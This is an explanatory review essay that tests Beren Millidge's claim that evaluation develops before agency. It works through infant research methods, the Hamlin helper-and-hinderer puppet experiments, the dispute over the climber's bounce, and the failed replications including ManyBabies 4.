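# Does the ability to judge develop before the ability to act? The evidence from infants, children, animals and AI systems

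## The claim and what it compares

The precedence claim is that a child can tell good outcomes from bad ones earlier, and more reliably, than the same child can bring the good ones about. The AI researcher Beren Millidge put it forward in May 2024, in an essay on whether AI systems will keep to human values as they grow more capable. According to Millidge, humans develop an understanding of values and the ability to assess situations by them much earlier and more robustly than the ability to steer outcomes. Millidge writes that young children are "very good at knowing what they want" and can tell when things are going otherwise, even in new situations, but are much worse at getting what they want.

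Many people who worry about AI expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations while the values that its developers trained into it fail to keep up. Millidge thinks the reverse more likely, on the ground that judging outcomes is easier than producing them, and child development is the last of five arguments for that view. The other four are these:

- Reward models, the components that developers train to score an AI system's outputs as people would, are often small and easy to train next to the policy, the part of the system that chooses what to do.
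- A judge who is unsure about an outcome can assume that it is bad and will mostly do fine, whereas an agent must handle uncertainty in just the right way to reach a particular result.
- Checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one, and Millidge takes the same gap to separate judging a situation from creating it.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or from being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones.

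Millidge makes the developmental argument in two sentences and cites no experiments, though it sounds plausible to many people who have watched a two-year-old fail to put on a shoe. Judging and acting each cover several abilities, so whether the argument is true depends on which ones are compared.

### Five abilities that "evaluation" can name

Evaluative competence is the ability to tell better outcomes, actions or individuals from worse ones. A child need not acquire all of it at once. The simplest form is having wants. A newborn who turns towards the breast and screws up her face at something bitter is treating some outcomes as better than others, and she can do this without thinking about them.

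Knowing one's own wants takes more, because the child needs enough of an idea of what would satisfy her to pick it out in advance or refuse a substitute. In the fourth argument, Millidge blames much human trouble on people not knowing what they want, and in the fifth credits young children with knowing it very well. Both can be true if the children know what they want among small things close at hand, such as a particular cup, while the adults are unsure about careers and marriages. But the ability that children have early would then be much more modest than the one adults lack.

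Social evaluation means liking or disliking an individual because of how it treated someone else, when the evaluator has nothing to gain or lose. The best-known infant experiments test this by showing infants a puppet that helps or hinders another.

Moral judgment means deciding that an act is right or wrong. Researchers usually test it by asking the child, which does not work with children too young to talk. Social evaluation does not always involve moral judgment. For example, a person can dislike a neighbour for snubbing a friend without thinking the neighbour did anything wrong.

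Acting on a judgment also requires motivation. A child who says everyone should get the same number of sweets, and then keeps most of them, has the judgment but too little motivation to act on it.

Millidge switches between these in the two sentences. The first is about understanding values, and the second is about wanting things and noticing when they don't come. The switch matters for the essay's purpose because an AI system that keeps to human values has to judge by what other people care about, while a toddler in a rage over the wrong cup judges by what she cares about herself.

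### Three levels of agency

Agentic competence is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, and it also comes in grades. The lowest is control of a movement, which even newborns have to some degree. *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements* found that in most of the newborn arm movements it studied, the anticipated end of the movement shaped its course. The paper calls these "intentions in action" and distinguishes them from "intentions to act", which need reflection and planning and are more typical of adults.

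The next grade is using a means to an end, and psychologists disagree about when it appears because they define it differently. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, a paper about babies and robots, sets out two definitions of a goal-directed action. The looser one requires only that the child organise the movement around an object, a person, a gesture or a posture, which very young infants seem to do. The stricter one defines a goal as a specific state of the world and requires that the agent act in order to reach it. The paper's example is a baby lying under a play gym with a bell on it. An observer who sees only the baby touch the bell cannot tell whether the baby had the sound in mind and touched the bell to get it, or had to see the bell again before touching it and the sound simply followed.

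Tools make the difference easier to see. *The development of problem solving in young children* (2011), a review, recommends tool use as the way to study problem solving before the age of three, because hand movements show how the child plans to reach the goal, and errors are as informative as successes. Chen and Siegler (2000) gave toddlers a choice of tools for getting a toy. The textbook figure *Toddlers’ problem solving* explains that the right tool needed a long enough shaft and a head at the right angle to it. Older toddlers were more likely to use a tool and to choose the right one, while younger toddlers more often just reached for the toy.

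Planning over many steps is the highest grade. The child has to keep the goal in mind while doing things that do not yet bring the goal closer, such as walking away from a toy to fetch a chair.

*Agency and Cognitive Development* offers a rival account, in which the growth of agency helps to explain why children learn what they do when they do. Infants are goal-directed agents from birth, who represent and learn about what is actually the case. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents, who can also imagine possibilities. At three to four years they become metacognitive agents, who can think about their own thinking. They learn about "objective/normative necessities", roughly how things must or ought to be, only after this last change. If that is right, moral judgment depends on an earlier change in how the child acts and decides, which is nearly the opposite of the precedence claim.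 This is a theory, and other readings of the same ages are possible, but it shows that the order Millidge treats as obvious is disputed.

### A toddler and a toy on a shelf

A toddler of about eighteen months sees a stuffed rabbit on a high shelf and wants it. When her father hands her the truck beside it, she pushes the truck away, so she seems to know what she wants. But she doesn't think to drag a chair over and climb up. Wanting, and knowing what she wants, have developed before planning over many steps. The precedence claim sounds obvious when these are the abilities being compared.

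In other pairs, such as moral judgment and the use of a means to an end, agency comes first. The toddler has had control of her reach for about a year, and she can try to get the rabbit by stretching out an arm and looking at her father. *Observing Children's Problem Solving*, a textbook chapter, describes this habit of looking towards an adult while reaching and treats the adult as a sort of problem-solving "tool". But if the rabbit belongs to her brother, she cannot yet say whether taking it would be wrong. In a year or two she may say that it is wrong and still take it.

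Two of the comparisons can be settled without experiments. Agentic competence is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, so wants cannot develop later than agency. Children show that they are moved by their judgments by acting on them, so they cannot show this before they are able to act. The open questions are whether knowing one's wants, social evaluation and moral judgment each develop before a particular level of agency.

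### What "before" could mean

One ability can develop before another in at least three senses. It may appear first, with some group of children showing a trace of it at an earlier age. It may become reliable first, so that most children succeed most of the time and in unfamiliar settings, which is closer to Millidge's word "robustly". Or it may reach the adult level first. The order can depend on which sense is used. For example, a ten-year-old carries a full glass across a room about as well as an adult does, while people keep revising their moral views for decades, so some abilities to act reach the adult level long before the ability to judge does.

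Even the point at which an ability first appears depends on the test. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) recounts the classic example, from research on object permanence, the belief that objects continue to exist when out of view. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under eight or nine months typically do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they could not represent hidden objects, and held more generally that infants become capable of intelligent behaviour by acting on things. In 1974 the psychologist T. G. R. Bower objected that the infants might lack only the motor skill to search.

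Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues found a way around the problem in 1985. They showed infants of five and a half months a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants' attention fell. The researchers then placed a box in the screen's path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though there were no box. Infants looked longer at the second, impossible event, but this difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path. Baillargeon later repeated the result with infants of four and a half months, and with those three-and-a-half-month-olds whose attention to the swinging screen had fallen quickly.

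Object permanence begins at three and a half months or at eight to nine, depending on whether the researcher measures looking or searching. The two measures differ by about five months for the same piece of knowledge, which has nothing to do with value. Anyone who dates judgment by where infants look, and agency by what they manage to do, therefore favours an earlier date for judgment before collecting any data. The quick habituators also show that an age of first appearance may describe only some of the infants in a group.

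### How to question a child who cannot speak

An infant under a year old cannot answer questions, so researchers rely on what the infant looks at and reaches for. Most of the evidence comes from four methods.

Habituation means repeating an event until the infant's attention falls to a preset level. Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, give the usual criterion for the puppet experiments. The show repeats until the infant looks for less than half as long over three later trials in a row as she did over the first three, or until fourteen trials have passed. The infants in that study needed ten trials on average. If the researcher then shows something different and the infant looks longer again, she has noticed the difference, but this doesn't show which event she prefers.

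Preferential looking presents two things side by side and compares how long the infant looks at each. It suits infants who cannot yet reach. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, considers it the least controversial of the looking methods because the conclusion adds little to the measurement: the infant sees a difference and looks longer at one side. For instance, babies only hours old come to look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's as they spend more time with her. If an infant looks equally at both, the result is uninformative, since the infant may see the difference but have no preference. A long look is also weak evidence of liking, because people stare at things that alarm them too.

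The drawbridge experiment uses the violation-of-expectation method. The researcher shows an infant one event that fits a rule and one that breaks it. If the infant looks longer at the event that breaks the rule, the researcher takes this as a sign that the infant did not expect it. The method is limited as a test of the precedence claim because it detects only expectations, and an infant can expect people to share equally without minding when they do not.

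Psychologists also dispute whether the method detects expectations at all. Paulus wants the field to abandon it because both test events differ from the earlier ones in many features, and nobody can know in advance which feature a baby will attend to. For example, in one well-known study of whether 15-month-olds understand false beliefs, boxes and a toy slice of watermelon move by themselves, and the researchers had to assume that this would not preoccupy the infants. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply that thousands of studies have used the method and that it lets researchers learn what infants know but cannot report.

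The best evidence on the dispute comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Sights that were merely new produced a similar effect, 0.24. If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because they were visually new, the same factors should affect both responses, but they didn't. Habituation was associated with a larger response to new sights but not to unexpected events, while older infants responded less to unexpected events but not to new sights. This is strong evidence against the charge that the method picks up only noise or visual novelty. However, the effect is small, and one of two checks for publication bias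 suggested that some weak results had gone unpublished. The studies also covered only falling objects and agents taking efficient routes to their goals, not fairness or kindness.

Manual choice is the main test of social evaluation. In the version that Nighbor and colleagues used, a duck puppet tries several times to open a clear box with a rattle inside. In some shows an elephant helps to lift the lid, and in others an elephant in a different-coloured shirt slams it shut. The parent, with the infant on their lap, then turns away from the stage and closes their eyes. An experimenter who does not know which elephant did what makes sure that the infant has looked at both, brings them within reach and asks, "Which one would you like to play with?" The first puppet that the infant looks at and touches at the same time counts as the choice. If ten seconds pass without a reach, the experimenter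 starts again. The researchers vary the helper's shirt colour and each puppet's side across infants, so that a preference for yellow or for the right-hand side should cancel out over the group.

According to *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, infants who can tell the two actions apart by their social value, and who think better or worse of each character accordingly, should come to prefer one character. In the first experiments of this kind, most infants reached for the helper. The inference also assumes that infants see a sock-like elephant as someone who helps. In *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues ask whether such simplified characters convey an idea like "prosociality" to infants at all. Either way, infants show their preference by reaching, so manual choice can detect social evaluation only in infants who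 already control their arms, and it cannot show that judging comes before the lowest level of agency.

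## The first experiments with helpers and hinderers

Psychologists at Yale University ran the first of these experiments on six- and ten-month-olds. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested whether infants would like or dislike a character after watching how it treated a stranger. The characters were flat wooden blocks, nine centimetres across, with large plastic eyes.

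### The climber on the hill

Hamlin (2015) describes the show in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*. A red disc, the climber, rests at the foot of a hill that has a gentle slope and then a steep one. The climber moves easily up the gentle slope to a landing, where it wiggles. Then it tries the steep slope twice, getting a third of the way up the first time and two-thirds the second, and comes back down each time. It slows as it rises and speeds up as it drops, as if it were struggling against gravity and then falling. Its pupils point uphill the whole time.

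The infant sees the climber's third attempt end in one of two ways. In the first, a helper comes in from below and bumps the climber up twice, and the climber reaches the top and bounces up and down for several seconds. In the second, a hinderer comes in from above and bumps the climber down twice, and the climber rolls end over end to the bottom. For some infants the helper is a blue square and the hinderer is a yellow triangle, and for others the shapes are swapped.

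The infants watched the two endings alternate until they habituated. An experimenter then offered them the square and the triangle. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did all 12 six-month-olds. If infants reached at random, all 12 would choose the helper in about one in 4,000 experiments, and at least 14 of 16 would in about one in 500.

Hamlin and colleagues tested whether infants simply prefer things that push upwards. They showed new infants the same two pushers, one moving a disc up the hill and the other moving it down. The disc had no eyes and never moved by itself. Only 6 of 12 ten-month-olds and 4 of 12 six-month-olds chose the one that pushed up, about what chance would give. A preference for upward pushes therefore cannot explain the first result. But the researchers had removed more than the eyes, because a disc that never moves by itself makes no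 failed attempts to climb and doesn't bounce at the top.

A third experiment tested whether infants were drawn to the helper or put off by the hinderer. Each infant saw either the helper or the hinderer, along with a neutral block that travelled the same path without touching the climber. In both age groups, seven of the eight infants who saw the helper preferred it to the neutral block, and seven of the eight who saw the hinderer preferred the neutral block. The infants seemed to be both drawn to the helper and put off by the hinderer.

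One weakness of the procedure is that parents held the infants on their laps. In the first experiment, the researchers told parents not to interfere but did not ask them to close their eyes, so a parent who understood the story could have tilted the baby towards the helper. In the third experiment, they asked the parents of the six-month-olds to close their eyes, and 14 of those 16 infants still chose the nicer block, so parents are unlikely to have produced the result.

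The infants in the first experiment also watched the climber go and sit beside the helper or the hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it went to the hinderer (5.0 seconds versus 3.8), which suggests they had not expected it to. Six-month-olds showed no reliable difference, though all of them had reached for the helper. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants evaluate others before they can infer how someone else will evaluate those same individuals.

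### Three-month-olds, boxes and balls

Three-month-olds cannot reliably reach for objects, so the same team measured which character they looked at longer, a method called preferential looking. To check that infants look longer at the character they like, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reviewed the videotapes of 11 of the original six-month-olds in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations* (2010). Ten of the 11 had looked longer at the helper before reaching for it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people generally look at what they are about to pick up.

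In the first experiment, 12 of the 24 infants saw the usual climber. They then looked at the helper for 13.1 seconds and the hinderer for 6.2, and ten of them looked longer at the helper. The other 12 infants saw the eyeless disc and showed no reliable preference between the pushers.

In the second experiment, another 24 infants compared one of the characters with a neutral block. Those who had seen the hinderer looked at it for 2.9 seconds and at the neutral block for 12.3. Those who had seen the helper looked at it for 8.2 seconds and at the neutral block for 8.6. Hamlin and colleagues interpreted this as a negativity bias, in which three-month-olds dislike a hinderer but do not yet like a helper.

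The review *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, which compares humans with other species, does not count this as social evaluation, because the infants showed no preference for the helper over the neutral block. That criterion is strict, since disliking someone for what they did is also an evaluation.

The three-month-olds matter more than the older infants to the claim that judgement develops before action, because only they were tested before they could reliably reach. They also could not travel up a slope, or anywhere else, by themselves. Some earlier research had suggested that infants of this age need experience of performing an action before they can recognise its goal in others, which would mean that acting has to come first. Hamlin and colleagues argue that their infants recognised the climber's goal without any such experience.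 They add that this goal was easy to recognise, because the infants needed only to see that the climber was heading uphill and that something had stopped it.

In 2011, Hamlin and Wynn tried two other stories. In one, a puppet opens a box and another slams it shut. Kasperbauer (2012) reports in a master's thesis, *Social Evaluations of 7- and 8-Month-Old Infants*, that 12 of 16 nine-month-olds and 13 of 18 five-month-olds chose the helper, or 25 of 34 infants in total. These majorities are clear but smaller than the nearly unanimous ones in the hill experiment.

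In the ball scenario, a cat puppet plays with a ball. The ball goes to another puppet, which either rolls it back or takes it away. Five-month-olds again preferred the helper. *An Eye-Tracking Study on Six Early Social-Emotional Abilities in Children* reports that three-month-olds did too.

In Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011), *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, five-month-olds preferred whoever was nice, no matter to whom. Eight-month-olds preferred a character that was nice to a helpful puppet, but also one that was nasty to an unhelpful puppet. The eight-month-olds' choices are harder to explain as a liking for certain movements, because the infants favoured kind or unkind treatment depending on who received it.

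### The bounce at the top of the hill

In Hamlin and colleagues' published videos of the hill show, the climber collides with both the helper and the hinderer but bounces only after the helper has pushed it to the top. Psychologists at the University of Otago noticed this and proposed, in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012), that infants dislike the collisions, but not as much as they like the bouncing. If so, infants would reach for the helper because they associate it with the bouncing, without understanding that it had helped.

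This explanation fits all the results of the 2007 study. The neutral block neither collided with the climber nor was paired with a bounce, so infants should have ranked it below the helper and above the hinderer, as they did. The eyeless disc did not bounce at the top or the bottom, so infants should have had no preference between the shapes that pushed it, and they had none. Hamlin and colleagues' control ruled out a liking for upward movement but could not rule out a liking for bouncing.

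Scarf and colleagues therefore built their own hill and tested ten-month-olds. They first removed the bounce and let eight infants choose between the helper and a neutral block. If infants were judging helpfulness, they should still have chosen the helper. Seven of the eight chose the neutral block. The sample was small, though Hamlin and colleagues had used groups of the same size for their neutral comparisons.

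Scarf and colleagues then varied when the climber bounced. They showed three groups of 16 infants the helper pushing the climber up and the hinderer pushing it down. In the first group, the climber bounced at the top, as in the original experiment, and 12 infants chose the helper. In the second, it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, and 12 chose the hinderer. In the third, it bounced in both places, and eight infants chose each character. On the social account, most infants in every group should have chosen the helper, because it gave the same help each time.

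Scarf and colleagues extended the idea to the other studies. They suggested that three-month-olds might enjoy bouncing less than older infants do, or might have trouble telling a bounce from a collision. In either case, they would avoid the hinderer without being drawn to the helper. Scarf and colleagues also argued that the box and ball shows contain eye-catching events, and that association could explain why eight-month-olds approved of nastiness toward nasty characters. They did not test any of these extensions.

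### Where the climber looks

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied in the same year that the Otago show differed from theirs in other ways besides the bounce. Hamlin lists three differences. The Otago climber's pupils were loose, so gravity pulled them down and the climber looked downhill for much of the show. It moved at the same fast speed in both directions, with no sign of struggling or falling. It also kept rising between the helper's bumps, as if it could climb alone, and started down before the hinderer touched it. Infants who could not tell what the climber wanted would have no reason to see one block as helpful and the other as obstructive.

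Hamlin then tested 98 infants aged 6 to 11 months in four conditions. Two groups watched the videos each laboratory had published. The other two watched new videos in which the climber struggled and fell convincingly. These new videos differed only in the climber's eyes and in whether it bounced at the top and tumbled to the bottom.

| Show | Climber's pupils | Bounce after help | If infants respond to the bounce | If infants respond to help | Chose the helper |
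|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Yale videos | Fixed uphill | Yes | Helper | Helper | 20 of 24 |
| Otago videos | Loose | Yes | Helper | No preference | 9 of 24 |
| New film | Fixed uphill | No | No preference | Helper | 19 of 25 |
| New film | Loose | Yes | Helper | No preference | 12 of 25 |

Both accounts predict that most infants who watch the original videos will choose the helper, so those videos cannot show which account is right. The accounts make different predictions for the other three conditions, and in each of these the infants chose as the social account predicts. When the climber did not bounce, 19 of 25 infants still chose the helper. When it bounced but did not look uphill, only 21 of 49 did.

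The difference between the two new films is modest, however. The split of 19 of 25 infants against 12 of 25 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Hamlin also excluded 34 infants from the two conditions with loose pupils, against 19 from the two with fixed pupils. About half of them were too fussy to test. The shows with a wandering gaze may have been harder to follow or less pleasant to watch. If so, the two groups of infants were not quite alike by the time they chose.

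### What each account leaves unexplained

The two laboratories disagree about what infants do when the climber's goal is unclear. The Otago infants chose whichever character was paired with the bounce. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom suggested that infants might use the bounce when they have no better cue, which fits the Otago results. If so, Hamlin's infants should also have used it when they watched the Otago videos, but only 9 of 24 chose the helper. The Otago infants saw a live show in which the climber rattled against the stage as it bounced, whereas Hamlin's infants watched a television. This might explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

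The result from the new film with loose pupils is also hard to explain on the social account. The climber made two failed attempts, slowing on the way up and falling back. An adult would see at once what it was trying to do, but infants showed no preference. Hamlin suggests that infants rely more on gaze than on movement to work out a goal, and proposes a test with a climber that has no eyes but moves purposefully.

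Hamlin points out that a climber bouncing at the top can look pleased to be there. By the same reasoning, a climber bouncing at the bottom might look pleased to be at the bottom, and then the "hinderer" has helped it. Infants who judged by how pleased the climber seemed would choose the helper when the climber bounced at the top, choose the hinderer when it bounced at the bottom, and split evenly when it did both. The Otago infants did exactly this, so moving the bounce cannot show on its own that infants were ignoring the climber's wishes. This explanation works less well for the eight infants who mostly preferred a neutral block to a helper, unless they took the push as unwelcome.

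The box scenario has no hill to bounce on, but a slamming lid could put infants off by itself. Hamlin and Wynn ran a control in which mechanical pincers replaced the puppets. If infants simply disliked the slam, they should have avoided the pincers that went with it, but 23 of 34 chose those pincers, according to Kasperbauer. That majority was not statistically reliable, though it is in the opposite direction from what the perceptual account predicts.

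Tan and Hamlin (2021), in *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy*, doubt that comparing conditions will settle the matter, because it is hard to match two shows on everything that might attract an infant's attention. They tracked the eyes of 34 five-month-olds during an animated version of the hill show. As a group, the infants looked longer at the helper after 12 events, but not after six. Infants with a stronger preference for the helper also tended to look in ways that suggested they understood the climber's unfulfilled goal, such as glancing ahead from the climber to the hilltop. This correlation is what one would expect if the preference depends on understanding the goal, but infants who pay closer attention in general might also do more of both.

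The evidence favours the social account for the Yale team's version of the hill experiment. The strongest evidence comes from the film in which the climber looks uphill and never bounces, because most infants still chose the helper and could not have been following a bounce. For the other scenarios, the case for the social account rests more on their variety. Explaining them all by what infants see and hear would require a different attraction for each scenario, and Scarf and colleagues demonstrated one only for the hill.

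### What a reach for the helper would show

Other laboratories have had mixed success repeating these results. If the effect is real, an infant who reaches for the helper is making a social evaluation, because she prefers one character to another based on what each did to a third. The comparisons with a neutral block suggest that, from six months, infants are both drawn to the helper and inclined to avoid the hinderer.

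Preferring the helper falls short of moral judgment, since an infant can avoid the hinderer without thinking that the hinderer ought to have acted differently. Infants who watch the hill show give no sign of holding the characters to a standard. In Hamlin's 2015 experiments, they looked equally long after helping and hindering, which Hamlin takes to mean that they did not expect one more than the other.

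Hamlin and colleagues made a modest claim in 2007. They wrote that the infants' evaluations share one essential component with moral judgment, since the infants had nothing to gain or lose from the climber's fate, but that much of a real moral system is beyond infants who cannot yet talk. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, is more ambitious and presents findings of this kind as evidence for an "innate moral core". *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, a later replication study, describes this core as a set of early abilities for inferring what others are like from how they behave, which lets infants pick out partners who are likely to cooperate. An infant could use all of these abilities purely for her own benefit.

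The 2007 paper's evolutionary argument supports the same interpretation. Hunting together and sharing food benefit only those who can tell cooperators from freeloaders, so natural selection would favour that ability. This gives an infant a reason to want the helper around, whether or not she cares what happens to the climber.

The choice test also measures preferences between characters, while Millidge's claim is mostly about outcomes. An infant's reach for the blue square shows which block she would rather have, but not whether she minds the climber being at the bottom of the hill.

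## Attempts to repeat the helper and hinderer experiments

Psychologists elsewhere soon tried to repeat the result. By 2015, Kiley Hamlin and her collaborators had collected most of the published evidence that infants reach for helpers. By Hamlin's own count, 179 of 215 infants (83%) reached for the helper across the hill, ball and box scenarios. If that figure holds for infants in general, any competent laboratory should find the preference by testing a few dozen.

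### Smaller attempts

In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Eliala Salvadori and colleagues report two attempts to repeat the box experiment, in which 12 of 16 nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. In the first, they followed the published description as closely as they could. A lion puppet struggled to open a box, and two dog puppets in red and blue shirts played the helper and hinderer. The only deliberate change was that parents kept their eyes closed during the show as well as during the choice. Fifteen of 24 infants chose the helper. If infants reached at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

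The team then asked Hamlin for advice. Hamlin's laboratory suggested soft music and animal stickers on the curtain, and sent a script for the choice test that specified where the experimenter should look while moving the puppets. Three new experimenters ran the second attempt with new puppets. The two who worked the puppets and offered the choice did not know how the first attempt had gone. This time 12 of 24 infants chose the helper.

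Hamlin afterwards pointed out differences in the staging. In the original show, the puppet that wants the toy jumps off the box about a second after the lid slams, pauses, and later lowers its head, as if it had given up and were unhappy. In Budapest it left the box as the lid slammed or just after, so infants may have thought the slam had knocked it over. The Budapest boxes also had smaller lids, which may have made the helper seem to do less of the work. Any of these details could matter, but nobody had previously said they were necessary.

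Salvadori and colleagues calculated that each attempt had a 77% chance of detecting a preference as strong as the original one, and that the two together had a 96% chance. But the calculation assumes that the results from the original 16 infants accurately reflect the strength of the preference, and results from so few infants rarely do. Across both attempts, 27 of 48 infants (56%) chose the helper. That result is compatible with no preference or with a true rate as high as 69%, but it is hard to reconcile with the 83% in Hamlin's count.

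Nighbor and colleagues got a similar figure from 20 infants who watched the box show. On the first choice, 65% took the helper. Over repeated choices, however, the infants did not consistently pick the same puppet, and they tended to reach towards one side.

Laura Schlingloff and two members of the Budapest team later tried the hill scenario, with more help from Hamlin than in any earlier attempt. Brandon Woo and Hamlin shared the animated films from their own replication. The Budapest researchers practised on 24 infants, sent Hamlin the recordings, and began the real experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. The journal agreed to publish the paper before its reviewers saw the results, so publication did not depend on whether the replication succeeded.

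*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* describes an experiment in which 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months watched three helping films and three hindering films, each 17 seconds long. The infants then reached for cardboard copies of the two characters. Sixteen chose the helper and 16 the hinderer. The Bayes factor was 4.6, which means this result was 4.6 times as probable if infants reach at random as it would be if every rate of helper choice, from none to all, were equally likely beforehand. This is moderate support for there being no preference.

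Six films may have been too few for the infants to habituate. Their looking time fell by only 22%, whereas Hamlin's laboratory had used a 50% drop as its criterion for habituation. But if the infants needed more time, those whose attention fell further should have been more likely to choose the helper, and they were not.

The films also bear on the dispute about bouncing. The climber bounces on the lower landing before the helper or hinderer arrives, and stands still once the other character has finished pushing. Infants therefore had no final bounce to associate with the helper. Scarf and colleagues' account predicts that they should have split evenly between the two characters, and they did. But Woo and Hamlin had found that 23 of 32 infants chose the helper after watching the same films.

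### Successes in other laboratories

Some researchers outside Hamlin's group did find a preference. Chae and Song (2018), in *Negativity bias in infants’ expectations about agents’ dispositions*, tested six- and ten-month-olds with a version of the hill scenario. One group saw a helper and the other saw a hinderer, each alongside a neutral character that followed the same path without touching the climber. Infants chose the helper more often than the neutral character, and the neutral character more often than the hinderer.

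Chae and Song's result matches the 2007 comparisons with a neutral character but is the opposite of Scarf and colleagues' finding that seven of eight infants preferred a neutral block to a helper. Chae and Song did not offer infants the helper and the hinderer together, so their study did not directly repeat the main test. They also showed infants the climber approaching one of the characters. Infants looked longer when it approached the hinderer than when it approached the neutral character, but made no such distinction between the helper and the neutral character. They seemed to expect the climber to avoid the hinderer without expecting it to seek out the helper.

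Results with older children are also mixed. According to Schlingloff and colleagues, a French-led team found a preference for the helper in the ball scenario among children aged one to three. Another team found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants. A third used the hill scenario with children aged one to two and found no reliable preference. The studies differ in story, age, staging and size, so it is unclear which of these explains the conflicting results.

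### ManyBabies 4

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that jointly repeat influential experiments on infants. Its fourth project, which Hamlin helped lead, tested the hill scenario. According to the project's page, the team aimed to repeat the video version of the show, which Hamlin had used to find the preference in 2015. A video lets every laboratory show infants exactly the same events. The journal *Developmental Science* accepted the plan before the project began, and the researchers registered their design and predictions in advance, which left them little room to adjust the analysis after seeing the data.

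Kelsey Lucca, Francis Yuen and colleagues published the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis, all aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. In the social condition, infants watched the usual climber, helper and hinderer. In the nonsocial condition, they watched one character push an inanimate object up the hill and another push it down. Every infant then reached for one of the two pushers. If infants evaluate helping, they should choose the helper more than half the time, and more often than infants in the nonsocial condition choose the character that pushed the object up.

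In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, and in the nonsocial condition, 55.85% chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. The small difference between them was the opposite of what the social account predicts.

Age made no difference either. If the preference develops between five and ten months, the older infants should have chosen the helper more often than the younger ones.

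The most obvious weakness is that the researchers left out 451 of the infants they tested, or 44%. However, losses of this size are common in experiments where a baby has to sit through a long show and then make a clear reach, as in the Budapest studies.

| Attempt | Show | Age | Tested | Left out | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest, box, first attempt | Live puppets | 9 months | 47 | 23 (49%) | 15 of 24 |
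| Budapest, box, second attempt | Live puppets | 9 months | 39 | 15 (38%) | 12 of 24 |
| Budapest, hill | Animated film | 14–16 months | 51 | 19 (37%) | 16 of 32 |
| ManyBabies 4, social condition | Video | 5.5–10.5 months | 1,018 (both conditions) | 451 (44%, both conditions) | 49.34% |

The exclusions could have concealed a preference for the helper only if the excluded infants would have chosen very differently from the rest. About 80% of them would have had to favour the helper for the rate in the social condition to reach 63%, the pooled figure from earlier studies of helping and hindering. Fussy and inattentive infants are unlikely to have understood the story better than the others.

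### What the correction changed

The paper originally reported a reliable effect of habituation, which was its one encouraging sign for the social account. Infants who had habituated to the show chose the helper or upward pusher 53.29% of the time, against 49.21% for those who had not. This suggested that infants might show a preference if they had taken in the events properly.

Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) withdrew that finding in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* because of a mistake in how they had coded the two conditions. They had entered the social condition as 1 and the nonsocial condition as 0. When a model allows habituation to have a different effect in each condition, the coefficient for habituation describes only the condition coded 0. The reported effect of 0.70 was therefore for the nonsocial condition, in which nobody receives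 any help.

When the researchers coded the conditions as 0.5 and −0.5, the coefficient described the average effect across both conditions and fell to 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.63. An average of 0.20 and an effect of 0.70 in the nonsocial condition imply an effect of about −0.30 in the social condition, where infants who had habituated to the helper and hinderer were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the helper. The Bayes factor of 1.73 in favour of no overall effect is too close to 1 to show whether habituation matters. The correction removes the one result that might have suggested that the infants merely needed to pay more attention, but it does not alter the study's conclusions.

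### Four explanations for the failure

The original finding may have been a false positive. Chance is a poor explanation, because 26 of the 28 infants in the first 2007 experiment chose the helper, a result that would occur about once in 660,000 experiments if infants reached at random. If the finding was a false positive, something other than an understanding of help probably drew the infants to one character, such as a bounce they enjoyed or a cue from a parent or experimenter. Some such influence would also have to have been present in the hill, box and ball shows. The finding may instead be real, and researchers in Hamlin's laboratory may have some skill with infants that they never wrote down. That was plausible in 2015 but is less so now that Hamlin has vetted one failed replication and helped to lead another.

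A second explanation is that the preference is real but much weaker than the early studies suggested. If 63% of infants prefer the helper, an experiment with 32 infants will find a statistically significant preference only about three times in ten, which would account for many of the failures in smaller experiments. However, the Budapest result of 16 out of 32 is low even allowing for chance variation around the original finding. Schlingloff and colleagues cite a calculation that, if the original study was sound, 95% of replications with 32 infants should find that at least 59% of infants choose the helper.

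ManyBabies 4 puts a tighter limit on how common the preference could be. If about half of the 567 infants were in the social condition, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true rate of choosing the helper after that video is unlikely to be much above 55%. If some infants always choose the helper and the rest reach at random, a rate of 55% would mean that one infant in ten has the preference, which is far from what Millidge means by "robustly". The original result, 26 of 28, would mean that more than eight in ten have it.

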